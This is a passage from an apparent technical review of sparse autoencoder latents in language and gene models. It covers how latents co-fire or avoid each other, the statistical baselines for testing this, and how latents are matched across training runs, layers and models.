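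Between 41% and 55% of latents had no annotation, but in the four layers tested, 95% to 98.5% of these shared a module with annotated latents. This result is weaker than it looks, because randomly assigning latents to eight large modules would put some annotated latents in every module and give a similar figure. Kendiukhov acknowledges that sharing a module may be almost unavoidable with so few modules.

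The same method found 76 modules across the 12 layers of scGPT, another model of gene activity, with 5 to 7 per layer. Since scGPT's dictionaries are less than half as wide as Geneformer's, Kendiukhov suggests that biology determines the number of modules more than the model does. This suggestion would be more convincing if the number stayed similar at other resolutions. The permutation test doesn't settle this, because it tests individual edges, not the division into modules.

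Unlike Li and colleagues, Kendiukhov found almost no relation between modules and decoder directions. The average similarity within modules exceeded that between modules by only 0.075 standard deviations. With about ten million pairs of latents and eight equal modules, this difference would be roughly 80 standard errors from zero if the pairs were independent. They are not, so the true significance is lower, but a negligible effect can still look highly significant in a large dictionary.

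Kendiukhov tested whether Geneformer had learned how genes control one another, using data from cells in which researchers had suppressed one of 100 genes. For 92 of the genes, at least one latent at layer 11 changed its activity. Forty-eight of the genes produce transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. The latents that changed corresponded to genes that the factor is known to control for only three of these 48 (6.2%).

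An SAE trained on a wider range of tissues raised this to five out of 48, but none of the five were among the original three. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer represents which genes are active together, but little about which genes control which. The test probably missed some correct responses because the database of known targets is incomplete, and it examined single latents instead of modules. Even so, the results show that latents can be organised into recognisable biological groups without representing the causal relations within them.

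### Concept graphs from a biology textbook

Winnicki and colleagues built graphs from a biology textbook, using Google's SAEs with about 65,000 latents for a Gemma model. After the filtering described earlier, they linked latents by Jaccard similarity and compared the groups in each graph with the book's chapters:

| Window | Chapter alignment | Subchapter alignment | Edge weight within chapters |
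|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 2.01 | 0.85 | 87% |
| Paragraph | 2.19 | 0.84 | 81% |
| Subchapter | 1.11 | 0.23 | 58% |
| Chapter | 1.00 | 0.25 | 23% |

The alignment scores are a scaled form of mutual information and can exceed 1. Co-activation within sentences and paragraphs recovered the book's structure best. Whole chapters probably did worse because many latents activate at least once in many chapters, so sharing a chapter is weak evidence that they are related.

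Shortening the window does not remove the influence of topic. In this book, sentence-level graphs matched the chapters much more closely than chapter-level graphs did.

The filter favors latents concentrated in particular chapters, which could produce much of this result, because two such latents can share many sentences only if they are concentrated in the same chapter. Repeating the analysis without this selection rule would show how much structure remains.

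Individual edges can also be misleading. One edge joined a latent labelled "yellow" to one for national parks, but most of the sentences behind it were about Yellowstone, so it reflected a place name rather than a combination of a colour and a park. To catch such cases, Winnicki and colleagues label each edge from sentences where both latents are present and compare these with sentences containing only one.

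### Which explanations remain

The four studies tested their groups in very different ways:

| Groups | Window | Random baseline | Repeated across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobes | 256 tokens | Shuffled labels and random directions | Five association measures |
| Feature families | One abstract | None | Two subjects and three dictionaries for each |
| Gene modules | One gene in one cell | Permutation test for each pair | 30 layers in two models |
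| Textbook graphs | Sentence to chapter | None | Four window lengths |

None of these papers compares its groups across SAEs that differ only in their random starting point. That comparison matters because the latents themselves can change with the starting point. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of latents were stable across starting points with 64 active at a time, but almost none were with 256.

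Communities could still be more stable than the latents in them. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that unstable latents often belong to a low-dimensional space that recurs across SAEs, although each SAE divides it into different latents. Researchers could test whether communities also recur by comparing the text that activates them instead of matching their latents one by one.

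Of the four explanations for co-firing, ambiguity is the least plausible for groups this large. An ambiguous word might activate a few competing latents on one token, but that would not explain a lobe of 8,000 latents or a family of topics found across whole abstracts.

Correlation in the corpus is the simplest explanation for the lobes and textbook graphs, and it could also explain the gene modules, since related latents respond to the same genes. The dictionary probably contributes too. It could create feature families by splitting a subject into subtopics, and hedging could explain why lobes match decoder directions.

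Models may still build concepts from reusable parts, but these results can be explained without that. Large communities may be the wrong place to look for such composition, because averaging over a group can hide how its members combine. *ISBC* found that the pattern of active and inactive bits within a community picked out more specific sets of documents than the whole community did. If models do compose concepts, the evidence is more likely to be in which members of a community fire together on a given token than in the community's boundaries.

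## Latents that avoid each other

Most of the groups described so far consist of latents that fire together more often than chance. Latents can also fire together less often than chance, or never. This is harder to show, because rare latents would seldom fire together even if they were independent. It still matters for finding concepts, since latents for Monday and Tuesday describe the same variable, the day of the week, even though no token is both.

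### How many meetings to expect

If two independent latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens, they should fire together about once in a million tokens. The number of shared tokens roughly follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of finding none is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number. With λ = 1, this probability is 0.37, so finding none is only weak evidence that the latents avoid each other. If each latent fires on 1% of tokens instead, λ is 100 and the probability is below one in 10⁴³.

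For one pair of latents chosen in advance, zero shared tokens is significant at the 5% level if the expected number, λ, is at least 3. Testing every pair in a dictionary requires a stricter threshold. A dictionary with 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs, and dividing the 5% by that number raises the required λ to about 22. At this stricter threshold, showing that two latents fire together half as often as expected requires a λ of about 130.

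For two latents with their dictionary's average firing rate, this gives:

| SAE | Width | Active latents per token | Expected shared tokens per million | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 80 | 24 | 0.9 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | 32,768 | 64 | 3.8 | 6 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | 65,536 | 64 | 0.95 | 26 million |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 49,152 | 30 | 0.37 | 64 million |

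The last column gives the sample size at which zero shared tokens would be statistically significant for a pair of latents, after correcting for the number of pairs. A few latents fire very often and raise the average firing rate, so most pairs need a larger sample.

With two million tokens, λ reaches 22 if two latents each fire on at least 0.33% of tokens, or if one fires on 0.01% and the other on 11%. Two rare latents therefore cannot be tested against each other, though almost any latent can be tested against a very common one. When Dorrell checked pairs of latents in GPT-2 small for a related property, he included only about 3,700 that were active enough.

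This also limits what Clarke and colleagues can conclude from finding that many pairs of latents co-activate much less often than expected. A large shortfall is good evidence that two latents avoid each other in their narrowest dictionary, but in their widest, any shortfall for an average pair is too small to measure.

The Poisson calculation also assumes that firings are scattered independently across tokens, which they are not. Suppose a million tokens come from 1,000 documents of equal length, and each of two latents fires on every token of ten documents and nowhere else. Both fire on 1% of tokens, so λ is still 100. But by chance they would share 0.1 documents on average, and the probability that they share none, and so never fire together, is about 0.90. A safer test shuffles whole documents instead of single tokens.

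A second baseline shows whether latents avoid each other inside the documents where both appear:

expected shared tokens = Σ a_d b_d / n_d,

where n_d is the length of document d, and a_d and b_d are the numbers of tokens in it on which each latent fires. A latent for computer code and one for poetry might fall far short of the ordinary expected count but not of this one, because they rarely appear in the same document. Monday and Tuesday latents would fall short of both.

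### Where avoidance comes from

The simplest reason for two latents to avoid each other is that their concepts are mutually exclusive. This is common on single tokens, because a latent that fires only on "Monday" avoids latents for "Tuesday" but also latents for "the" and "however". Exclusion therefore doesn't show that two latents belong to the same variable, such as the day of the week. Measuring co-activation over a longer window can help, since timetables and news reports often mention several days. The Monday and Tuesday latents should be positively associated within a passage even though they never fire on the same token.

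Absorption can stop a general latent from firing wherever a specific one fires, even without an L1 penalty. *A is for Absorption* describes a toy experiment with 12 perpendicular features and a BatchTopK SAE that kept an average of two latents active per input. The parent feature was active on 40% of inputs, and the SAE still learned a clear absorption pattern for the parent and its child.

Feature splitting has a similar effect, for example when latents for geometry and topology replace one for mathematics. Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting in which the general latent becomes a leftover category, such as "mathematics, but none of the specific kinds". In both cases, the SAE replaces a hierarchy with categories that exclude each other. Under his theory, an optimal dictionary can contain such categories but not a hierarchy.

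These relations depend on the text used to measure them. Dorrell found no perfectly nested pairs when he ran a GPT-2 SAE on the kind of English web text it was trained on. But on French Wikipedia, a latent for French loan words fired so widely that a latent for words such as "as" and "like" never fired without it. Researchers should therefore test avoidance on more than one corpus.

The choice of baseline can reverse the result. O'Neill and colleagues describe families of scientific topics in which the children fire with their parent but rarely with each other. Suppose a parent fires on 2% of abstracts, and each child fires independently on 10% of those. Each child then fires with the parent on 0.2% of all abstracts, but two children fire together on only 0.02%, a tenth as many. Yet that is 50 times the 0.0004% expected from two unrelated latents that each fire on 0.2% of abstracts. To show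 that the children are alternatives, researchers would have to show that they fire together less often than chance among the abstracts where the parent fires.

Additional measurements can help to separate the sources:

| Source of avoidance | Useful check |
|---|---|
| Exclusive concepts | The latents avoid each other in SAEs with different designs |
| Absorption | The specific latent's decoder direction includes the general concept |
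| Splitting | The latents together cover the firings of one latent in a narrower dictionary |
| Competition for active slots | Both latents score well before the SAE applies its limit |
| No negative activations | The two decoder directions are nearly opposite |

### Competition in a TopK dictionary

A TopK SAE produces some avoidance whatever the text is about. Let s_i be 1 when latent i fires and 0 when it is silent, and let p_i be its firing rate. If exactly k latents fire on every token, the s_i always add up to k. A constant has no variance, so

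0 = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) + 2 Σ cov(s_i, s_j),

where the first sum runs over latents and the second over every pair once. The first sum is positive, so the covariances must add up to a negative number. If all m latents fire equally often, with p = k/m, the average covariance is

−p(1 − p) / (m − 1),

and the average correlation is −1/(m − 1).

In a dictionary with 32,768 latents and k = 64, that correlation is about −0.00003. An average pair shares 1.6% fewer tokens than it would if the latents were independent, which is far too little to explain why two common latents never activate on the same token. The shortfall is much larger in toy models. With 12 latents and k = 2, it is 45%.

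The shortfall is also uneven. With k = 64, every token has exactly 2,016 co-firing pairs. If some pairs co-fire far more often than chance, others must co-fire less often than chance to keep the total fixed. A dictionary with strong clusters will therefore have many pairs below chance, even if none of their concepts exclude each other. Latents that usually rank near the cut-off are probably affected most, because a small change in another latent's score can displace them.

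ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs do not fix the number of active latents on each token. If that number varies enough, the average covariance between latents is positive.

### What the sign of a coupling can mean

Bhalla and colleagues interpret the signs of their Ising couplings as evidence of how an SAE represents a continuous concept, such as temperature. In capture, a fixed group of latents fires together across the whole range, and the couplings are positive. Tiling, where different latents cover different parts of the range, can take two forms. In shattering, each latent covers a separate part, and the couplings are negative. In dilution, several redundant latents cover each part, so latents for the same part have positive couplings and those for distant parts have negative ones.

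To summarise a group, the researchers define its signed cohesion as

ρ = (positive couplings − negative couplings) / number of pairs.

A group counts as capture if ρ is above a positive threshold and the group has about as many latents as the concept has dimensions. Shattering and dilution both involve many more latents. In shattering, ρ is strongly negative, while in dilution it is closer to zero.

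Suppose six latents cover a temperature scale, so there are 15 pairwise couplings. If each latent covers a different part of the scale, all 15 couplings are negative and ρ is −1. If three cover the cold half and three the warm half, six couplings are positive and nine are negative, so ρ is −0.2. If the latents form three redundant pairs, three couplings are positive and twelve are negative, so ρ is −0.6. The definition doesn't set a threshold, but with a threshold of 0.5, this last group would count as shattered even though half its latents are redundant.

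Signed cohesion also ignores the size of the couplings. A TopK limit can create many weak negative couplings, and each one that the fitting penalty doesn't remove counts as much as a strong one.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and analysed the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. For concepts such as age, temperature, weekdays and years, they selected latents one at a time, starting with the most useful, and measured how well the selected latents reconstructed the concept. Accuracy levelled off only after they had selected many more latents than the concept had dimensions. Because of this and the mixed signs of the couplings, they conclude that these SAEs are in dilution, the mixed regime.

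The reconstruction curve is an average over concepts and SAE types, so individual concepts could differ. For weekdays, a map of the most active latents showed separate regions for each day, which looks closer to shattering. The mixed regime therefore describes these SAEs well overall, but not necessarily every concept in them.

### Pairs that point in opposite directions

Some latents rarely activate together because activations in an ordinary SAE cannot be negative. A latent can add its direction to the reconstruction but not subtract it, so a variable that moves both ways along a line needs two latents with opposite decoder directions.

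Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied such pairs among dense latents, which they define as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They gave each latent an antipodality score:

score_i = max over j of cos(e_i, e_j) × cos(d_i, d_j),

where e and d are encoder and decoder directions. The score is close to 1 if another latent is nearly opposite in both. Near-duplicates would also score highly, but the researchers checked that the highest scores came from opposites. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern appeared in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and in both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

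Gao and colleagues had earlier found opposing latents among the densest in their GPT-2 SAEs. The less dense latent in each pair seemed uninterpretable, and they suspected a failure of optimisation, in which one latent cancels unwanted activity in the other. Co-activation can help decide between the two explanations. Cancelling requires both latents to fire on the same token, whereas latents for opposite ends of a line should fire on different tokens. A shortage of shared tokens is easy to detect in latents this dense, because two independent latents that each fire on 40% of tokens would fire together on about 160,000 tokens in a million.

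Sun and colleagues found pairs of latents that fire alternately. In one document, one latent of a pair from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B fired on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another document, the same two latents separated healthcare from a press conference. The pair may track which of two topics is current, with the topics depending on the document. A language model could describe one of these latents quite specifically from examples in a single document, but its descriptions became vague when the examples came from different documents.

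Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from SAE training. They removed the directions spanned by the dense latents from Gemma's layer 25 activations and trained a new SAE on the result. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions spanned by an equal number of less active latents did not have this effect. The dense signal is therefore in the model's activations, although its division into two latents could still come from the SAE.

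Dorrell explains the division mathematically. For a variable that lies on a single line, an optimal SAE with a small L1 penalty sets its constant b to the variable's median, because this minimises the total distance the latents must cover. If the variable is at its minimum on more than half of the tokens, the median is that minimum, and one latent is enough. Otherwise some values lie on each side of the median, and the SAE needs two opposing latents, each active on at most half of the tokens. Adding more latents would not help, even if the data had an isolated clump of high values.

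If a variable is zero on 40% of tokens and positive on the rest, its median is above zero, so one latent fires on high values and the other on low ones, including every token where the variable is zero. The second latent could look uninterpretable because it fires partly on the variable's absence.

SAEs that allow negative activations can represent both ends of an axis with one latent. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes a design that keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values, so positive and negative sentiment, for example, can share a latent. According to Dorrell, the dense opposing pairs disappear in this kind of SAE.

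However, opposite directions do not usually have opposite meanings. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, trained another signed design on two small language models. Between 4% and 77% of latents, depending on the model and the part of it they studied, were active enough in both directions to measure. But in a blinded audit, judges could rarely name an opposition between a latent's two sides. The same was true of nearly opposite pairs in ordinary SAEs. One signed latent was active in one direction for "Parent Revolution", an education group, and in the other for media owned by Rupert Murdoch. An SAE can apparently use opposite directions for unrelated things, so knowing that two latents avoid each other and point in opposite directions is not enough to label them as opposites such as hot and cold.

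### What positive association misses

For sparse latents, common association scores barely distinguish pairs that avoid each other from pairs that are independent. Jaccard cannot fall below 0, and it is only 0.005 for two independent latents that each fire on 1% of tokens. Phi can be negative, but for two latents this sparse it ranges from about −0.01 to 1. It can be strongly negative only for dense latents, such as two that each fire on 40% of tokens but never together, which have a phi of −0.67. A graph that keeps only the highest scores therefore drops every mutually exclusive pair.

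This affects which groups researchers find. In GPT-2 small, the seven latents for the days of the week ended up in one cluster because of the hub latent that marks a missing space. Without this hub, Clarke and colleagues' method would probably have left them isolated. The method omitted the latent for "one" from the number-word cluster for a similar reason.

Bhalla and colleagues avoid this problem by clustering the absolute values of the couplings. This can recover a range that an SAE has divided into parts, but it can also group latents that merely fire on different words or compete for the same slots. Their check that each group is low-dimensional helps remove some of these mistaken groups. It would also help to check that the latents replace one another in otherwise identical sentences, as those for Monday and Tuesday do.

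Rare latents remain a problem for any such method, because a negative link can't be detected between two latents that would seldom fire together by chance. A latent with no edges in a graph of positive associations may be independent of the others, too rare to test, or one of several alternatives that encode a single variable. The graphs by Clarke and colleagues show only that most latents have no strong positive link, which is weaker than their conclusion that most latents are independent.

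## Matching latents across layers and dictionaries

If a co-activation cluster reappears when researchers train a second SAE on the same activations, it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. To check whether it reappears, researchers first have to work out which latents in the two dictionaries correspond, because latent 512 in one has no special relation to latent 512 in the other.

### Finding partners by behaviour

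The most direct method is to run the same tokens through both dictionaries and calculate the Pearson correlation between every latent in one and every latent in the other. Two dictionaries with 32,768 latents each have about 1.07 billion such pairs. Researchers then match latents in one of two ways. Best-partner matching pairs each latent with the one in the other dictionary that correlates with it most, so several latents can have the same partner. One-to-one matching uses each latent only once and looks for the assignment with the highest total correlation, usually with the Hungarian algorithm.

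Suppose dictionary A has a latent for the names of shapes, which fires on 10,000 of a million tokens. Dictionary B has a latent for round shapes, which fires on 6,000 of those tokens, and a latent for angular shapes, which fires on the other 4,000. If every latent always fires at the same strength, the correlations are as follows, with values near zero shown as 0:

| | B: round | B: angular | B: article |
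|---|---|---|---|
| A: shape | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0 |
| A: article | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A: question mark | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One-to-one matching pairs shape with round and article with article. That leaves the angular latent with the question mark latent, so A seems to have no equivalent for angular shapes. Best-partner matching from B to A resolves this by pairing both the round and angular latents with shape. Only the question mark latent has no real counterpart. The direction matters because matching from A to B pairs shape with round and leaves angular without a partner.

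Even best-partner matching fails if researchers accept only strong correlations. A minimum correlation of 0.7 would exclude the angular latent, and a minimum of 0.95 would exclude the round one too. But the summed activity of the round and angular latents has a correlation of 1 with the shape latent, so a latent without a partner may still correspond to a group of latents.

### Two SAEs trained on the same data

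Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched latents by their weights rather than their activations on text, running the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

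Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the same feedforward layer of the small open model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Adding more SAEs increased the share of matched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on the same Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

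The overlap fell when the Pythia dictionary was wider or had more active latents, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause, because absorption gets worse with longer training and with fewer active latents, while the overlap improves in both cases. The unmatched latents are not all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model given that label could identify well when the latent was active, but its similarity to its assigned partner was only 0.10.

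Firing frequency does not consistently predict whether a latent has counterparts in other SAEs. The latents that fired most often tended to have counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and the rarest had none, but in between, many unmatched latents fired more often than fully shared ones. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* also found frequency to be a weak predictor. Given one stable and one unstable latent, frequency alone would identify the stable one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary would identify it about 82% of the time. Latents in crowded regions were more stable, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

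The training method matters more. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and checked how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the others. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. They also tested other designs:

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
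|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |

The L1 design is the most stable but the worst at reconstructing activations. The GPT-2 dictionaries that Clarke and colleagues used also have an L1 penalty, so their clusters are probably less sensitive to the random initialization than clusters from a TopK dictionary would be.

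### Do weights and activity agree?

Comparing weights requires no text, but it can give a different answer from comparing activity. The earlier toy model of absorption makes this easy to see. Take one SAE that represents "animal" and "dog" separately and another with full absorption, where the animal latent is silent on dogs and the dog latent's decoder adds both features. Comparing each latent with its namesake in the other SAE gives:

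| Latent | Correlation of firing | Encoder cosine | Decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Dog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The two dog latents fire on exactly the same inputs, so activity matching treats them as identical. But removing one deletes only "dog" from the reconstruction, while removing the other also deletes "animal", so a perfect match by activity doesn't show that two latents have the same causal role. The two animal latents have the same decoder direction, and so the same effect on the reconstruction whenever they fire, but one never fires on dogs. A perfect match by decoder direction therefore doesn't show that two latents fire on the same inputs.

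In trained SAEs, latents that match strongly by weight usually have similar activations. In *Neighbor Crowding*, latents that were stable by decoder direction had a median activation correlation of 0.90 with their partners, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best candidates. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* compares GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents and reports that, for pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in activation similarity. Neither result rules out that a latent that has no match by weight could still match another latent, or a group of latents, by activation.

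One-to-one and best-partner matching gave similar results when the two dictionaries had the same width. Paulo and Belrose found nearly the same shared fraction with both, and Gerasimov and colleagues obtained almost identical sets of matched latents. Splitting between training runs may be more common than this agreement suggests, because the 0.7 cosine threshold could hide it. If a latent's direction is an equal mix of n perpendicular directions in the other dictionary, its cosine with each is 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two directions and 0.58 for three. An equal three-way split therefore fails the threshold under both rules.

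Similarity scores also need a baseline. In a space of 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others has a cosine of about 0.15, so 0.7 is far above chance, but an average score of 0.2 would be weak evidence that the latents match. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs trained with limited compute whose reconstruction error seemed to have settled while their decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of chance, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that another run would find the same latents.

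### Exchanging latents between small and large dictionaries

Between dictionaries of different widths, one-to-one matching must leave some latents without partners. The test in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that moves latents between SAEs, called stitching, has five steps:

1. Calculate the decoder cosine between every latent in the small SAE and every latent in the large one.
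2. Label a large-SAE latent "novel" if its best cosine is below a threshold, which was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B.
3. Add the novel latents to the small SAE and measure the reconstruction error.
4. Link the remaining latents to every small-SAE latent above the threshold, and find the connected groups.
5. Remove each group's small-SAE latents and insert its large-SAE latents in their place.

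The last step swaps whole groups because inserting a matched latent on its own adds the same information a second time. If the small SAE already adds 2 units of the "circle" direction, a second circle latent raises the total to 4 and increases the error.

Adding novel latents generally reduced the error. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match in the smaller SAE, which had 768 latents. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On tokens where the "make sure" latent fired, the smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher.

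Swapping the matched groups also reduced the error on average, and it lowered L0. The researchers could alternate additions and swaps to move step by step from a dictionary with 768 latents to one with 12,288.

Some connected groups had one small-SAE latent and several large-SAE latents, the usual pattern of feature splitting. In others, a single large-SAE latent matched several small-SAE latents, as a "blue square" latent would match "blue" and "square". The second kind of group could reveal composition, where a wide dictionary has replaced a co-firing pair with one latent. To confirm this, researchers would need to check that the single latent fires where the pair fired together in the small SAE. The method would miss larger combinations, because with a threshold of 0.7, an equal mix of three perpendicular directions counts as novel even if the small SAE already represents all three.

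### From one layer to the next

Researchers can also match latents between the layers of one model, where the activations differ but the tokens are the same. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, did this for GPT-2 small, using one SAE per layer with 24,576 latents each. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and compared every pair of latents in neighbouring layers, about six billion pairs, using four measures:

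- Pearson correlation of the activation strengths.
- Jaccard similarity.
- Sufficiency, the share of the earlier latent's firings on which the later one also fires.
- Necessity, the share of the later latent's firings on which the earlier one also fires.

For the last three, a latent counted as firing if it reached 20% of its own maximum strength.

The researchers treated a latent as passed through if its correlation with some latent in the next layer was at least 0.95. They chose this threshold by judging whether the labels of sample pairs meant the same thing. A latent for panic passed through several layers, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. But at each layer, more than half of latents had no match this strong in the next layer, rising to about 80% in the later layers.

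These figures probably overstate how much the model changes between layers. The earlier shape latent would count as disappearing if the next SAE split it into separate latents for round and angular shapes. Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing latents in the next SAE's reconstruction error and found no sign of them, so they also suspect splitting or merging. Some latents would fail to match even if both SAEs were trained on the same layer, because separate training runs differ. Training two SAEs on each layer and matching their latents at the 0.95 threshold would show how many fail for this reason.

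The opposite bias is also possible. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google's researchers that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same random seed, so matches between SAEs at different layers could come partly from their shared initialization.

Some latents appeared to combine earlier ones like logic gates. A layer 2 latent for Estonia almost never fired unless two layer 1 latents also fired (necessity was at least 0.999 for each), one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. The researchers describe this as resembling an AND gate. For OR gates, they looked for a later latent that fired whenever either of two earlier ones did. They give examples of both kinds of gate but do not say how many latents behave this way.

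High necessity isn't enough to establish an AND gate, because the later latent must also fire whenever both inputs are active. Suppose two earlier latents fire together on 400 tokens, and a later latent fires on 100 of those and nowhere else. Necessity is 1 for both inputs, but the later latent doesn't fire on the other 300 tokens where both are active. Any very specific latent would pass the necessity test with two general ones. Similarly, high sufficiency doesn't rule out a third cause in an OR gate. A complete test would also measure how often the later latent fires when both AND inputs are active, or when neither OR input is.

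Balcells and colleagues also used the Leiden and Louvain algorithms to find communities in the graph of all layers. The simplest communities were chains with one latent per layer. Others branched. In one, a layer 2 latent responded to "evidence" in law, economics and science, while a layer 4 latent responded only to evidence in court. Not every community was coherent; one combined the names Allen and Adams. The links describe correlation, and stronger correlation was only weakly associated with a larger effect from ablating the earlier latent.

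### Across language models

Separately trained models don't use the same directions. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a LessWrong post, reports that the activation spaces of two transformers trained from different seeds differ by what looks like a random rotation. Comparing decoder directions directly is then meaningless, but latents can still be compared by their activity on the same tokens. Bricken and colleagues matched latents between two one-layer models this way in 2023.

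Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, applied this to Pythia-160M and a Mamba model of similar size, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. For each Pythia latent, they found the highest correlation with any latent in any Mamba layer over a million tokens. They compared the average with two easier cases:

| What differs | Average best correlation |
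|---|---|
| The architecture (Pythia and Mamba) | 0.74 |
| The Pythia model's training seed | 0.76 |
| The SAE's training seed only | 0.81 |

Most of the gap from a perfect correlation therefore appears even when the language model is the same. The average of 0.81 is not directly comparable to the 42% of shared latents in Paulo and Belrose's study, because Wang and colleagues used L1 SAEs, searched every layer and averaged the correlations instead of counting those above a threshold.

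The best-matched pairs, with correlations near 1, usually responded to a single token, such as a suffix or a punctuation mark. More complex latents often shared a theme with their partners but differed in which examples activated them most, so their correlations were about 0.3 to 0.8. Correlation therefore understates agreement on abstract concepts, which are the most likely to be made up of parts.

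Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired latents by their activity. They then removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or similar tokens, pairs with no top token in common, and many-to-one matches, which typically left about 20% of pairs. For the remaining pairs, they tested whether the two sets of decoder directions were arranged alike, regardless of rotation.

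The main dimensions of the latent sets from layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B aligned well, scoring 0.70 against 0.009 for random pairings. Distances between individual latents agreed much less, scoring 0.195. Groups of latents for emotions, time and other subjects also scored well above random pairings in most cases. The broad arrangement of concepts may therefore be more alike than the details, but this applies only to latents that had already passed the filters.

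The sample was also small. Lan and colleagues used 22,500 tokens for the Gemma models, so a latent that fires once per 10,000 tokens would fire about twice. If another latent fired only once, on one of those two tokens, the correlation between them would be about 0.71. Lan and colleagues report that using more tokens did not drastically change their results.

An alternative is to train one dictionary for several models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) does this for four models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent is supposed to mean the same thing in all four. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs. When active latents were selected separately for each model, their activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of separate SAEs matched after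 training. This shows that separate SAEs can miss a common description that fits all four models nearly as well. Because training rewards agreement across models, the correlation isn't evidence that they represent concepts identically.

### Unstable latents in a stable space

The same can happen within one model. Suppose three latents in one SAE point along the perpendicular axes of a three-dimensional space, and three latents in another point along

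(2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3.

These directions are also perpendicular to each other and span the same space, but no cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so a threshold of 0.7 would leave every latent unmatched. Yet both SAEs could reconstruct every vector in the space if each also had latents for the opposite directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that this may explain the recurring space of unstable latents mentioned earlier. In GPT-2, they found that the main dimensions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents captured other SAEs' unstable latents nearly as well as its own. However, the effective dimension of this space was 59% to 65% of the 768 available, compared with about 80% for stable latents. Even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of the variation in randomly placed vectors, so only overlap beyond that is evidence of shared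 structure.

A synthetic test shows that features lying in a single plane can produce unstable latents. The data had 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them in one plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in almost every SAE, while latents for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers caution that this does not prove that all unstable latents in language models have the same origin. In GPT-2, more training did not eliminate unstable latents, and their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

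*Neighbor Crowding* tested whether latents count as stable only because a crowded space always contains some nearby direction. If so, matched latents in crowded regions should often fire on different tokens. Instead, they agreed best there, with a median correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.87 for the most isolated latents. Stable latents therefore seem to be real individual matches, and the ambiguous matches are mainly among unstable latents.

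Neither study matches individual co-activation clusters between SAEs. The space that Gerasimov and colleagues compared contains all the unstable latents, so it could recur even if no single cluster did. Matching clusters latent by latent would be too strict. If each latent independently had a 42% chance of having a counterpart, both latents would have one in only 18% of edges, and all five would have one in only about 1% of five-latent clusters. Researchers could instead compare the text that activates each cluster, as with the larger communities, or the spaces that the clusters span.

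If a cluster recurred across SAEs with different random starts, it would be unlikely to be an accident of initialization. But if those SAEs were trained on the same corpus with the same penalty, the cluster could still be an effect of the corpus or the dictionary. Even if it also recurred with other penalties and other text, only the firing patterns would be known to match. As with the two dog latents, clusters that fire on the same tokens can have different effects when researchers remove them.

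## Does firing together mean working together?

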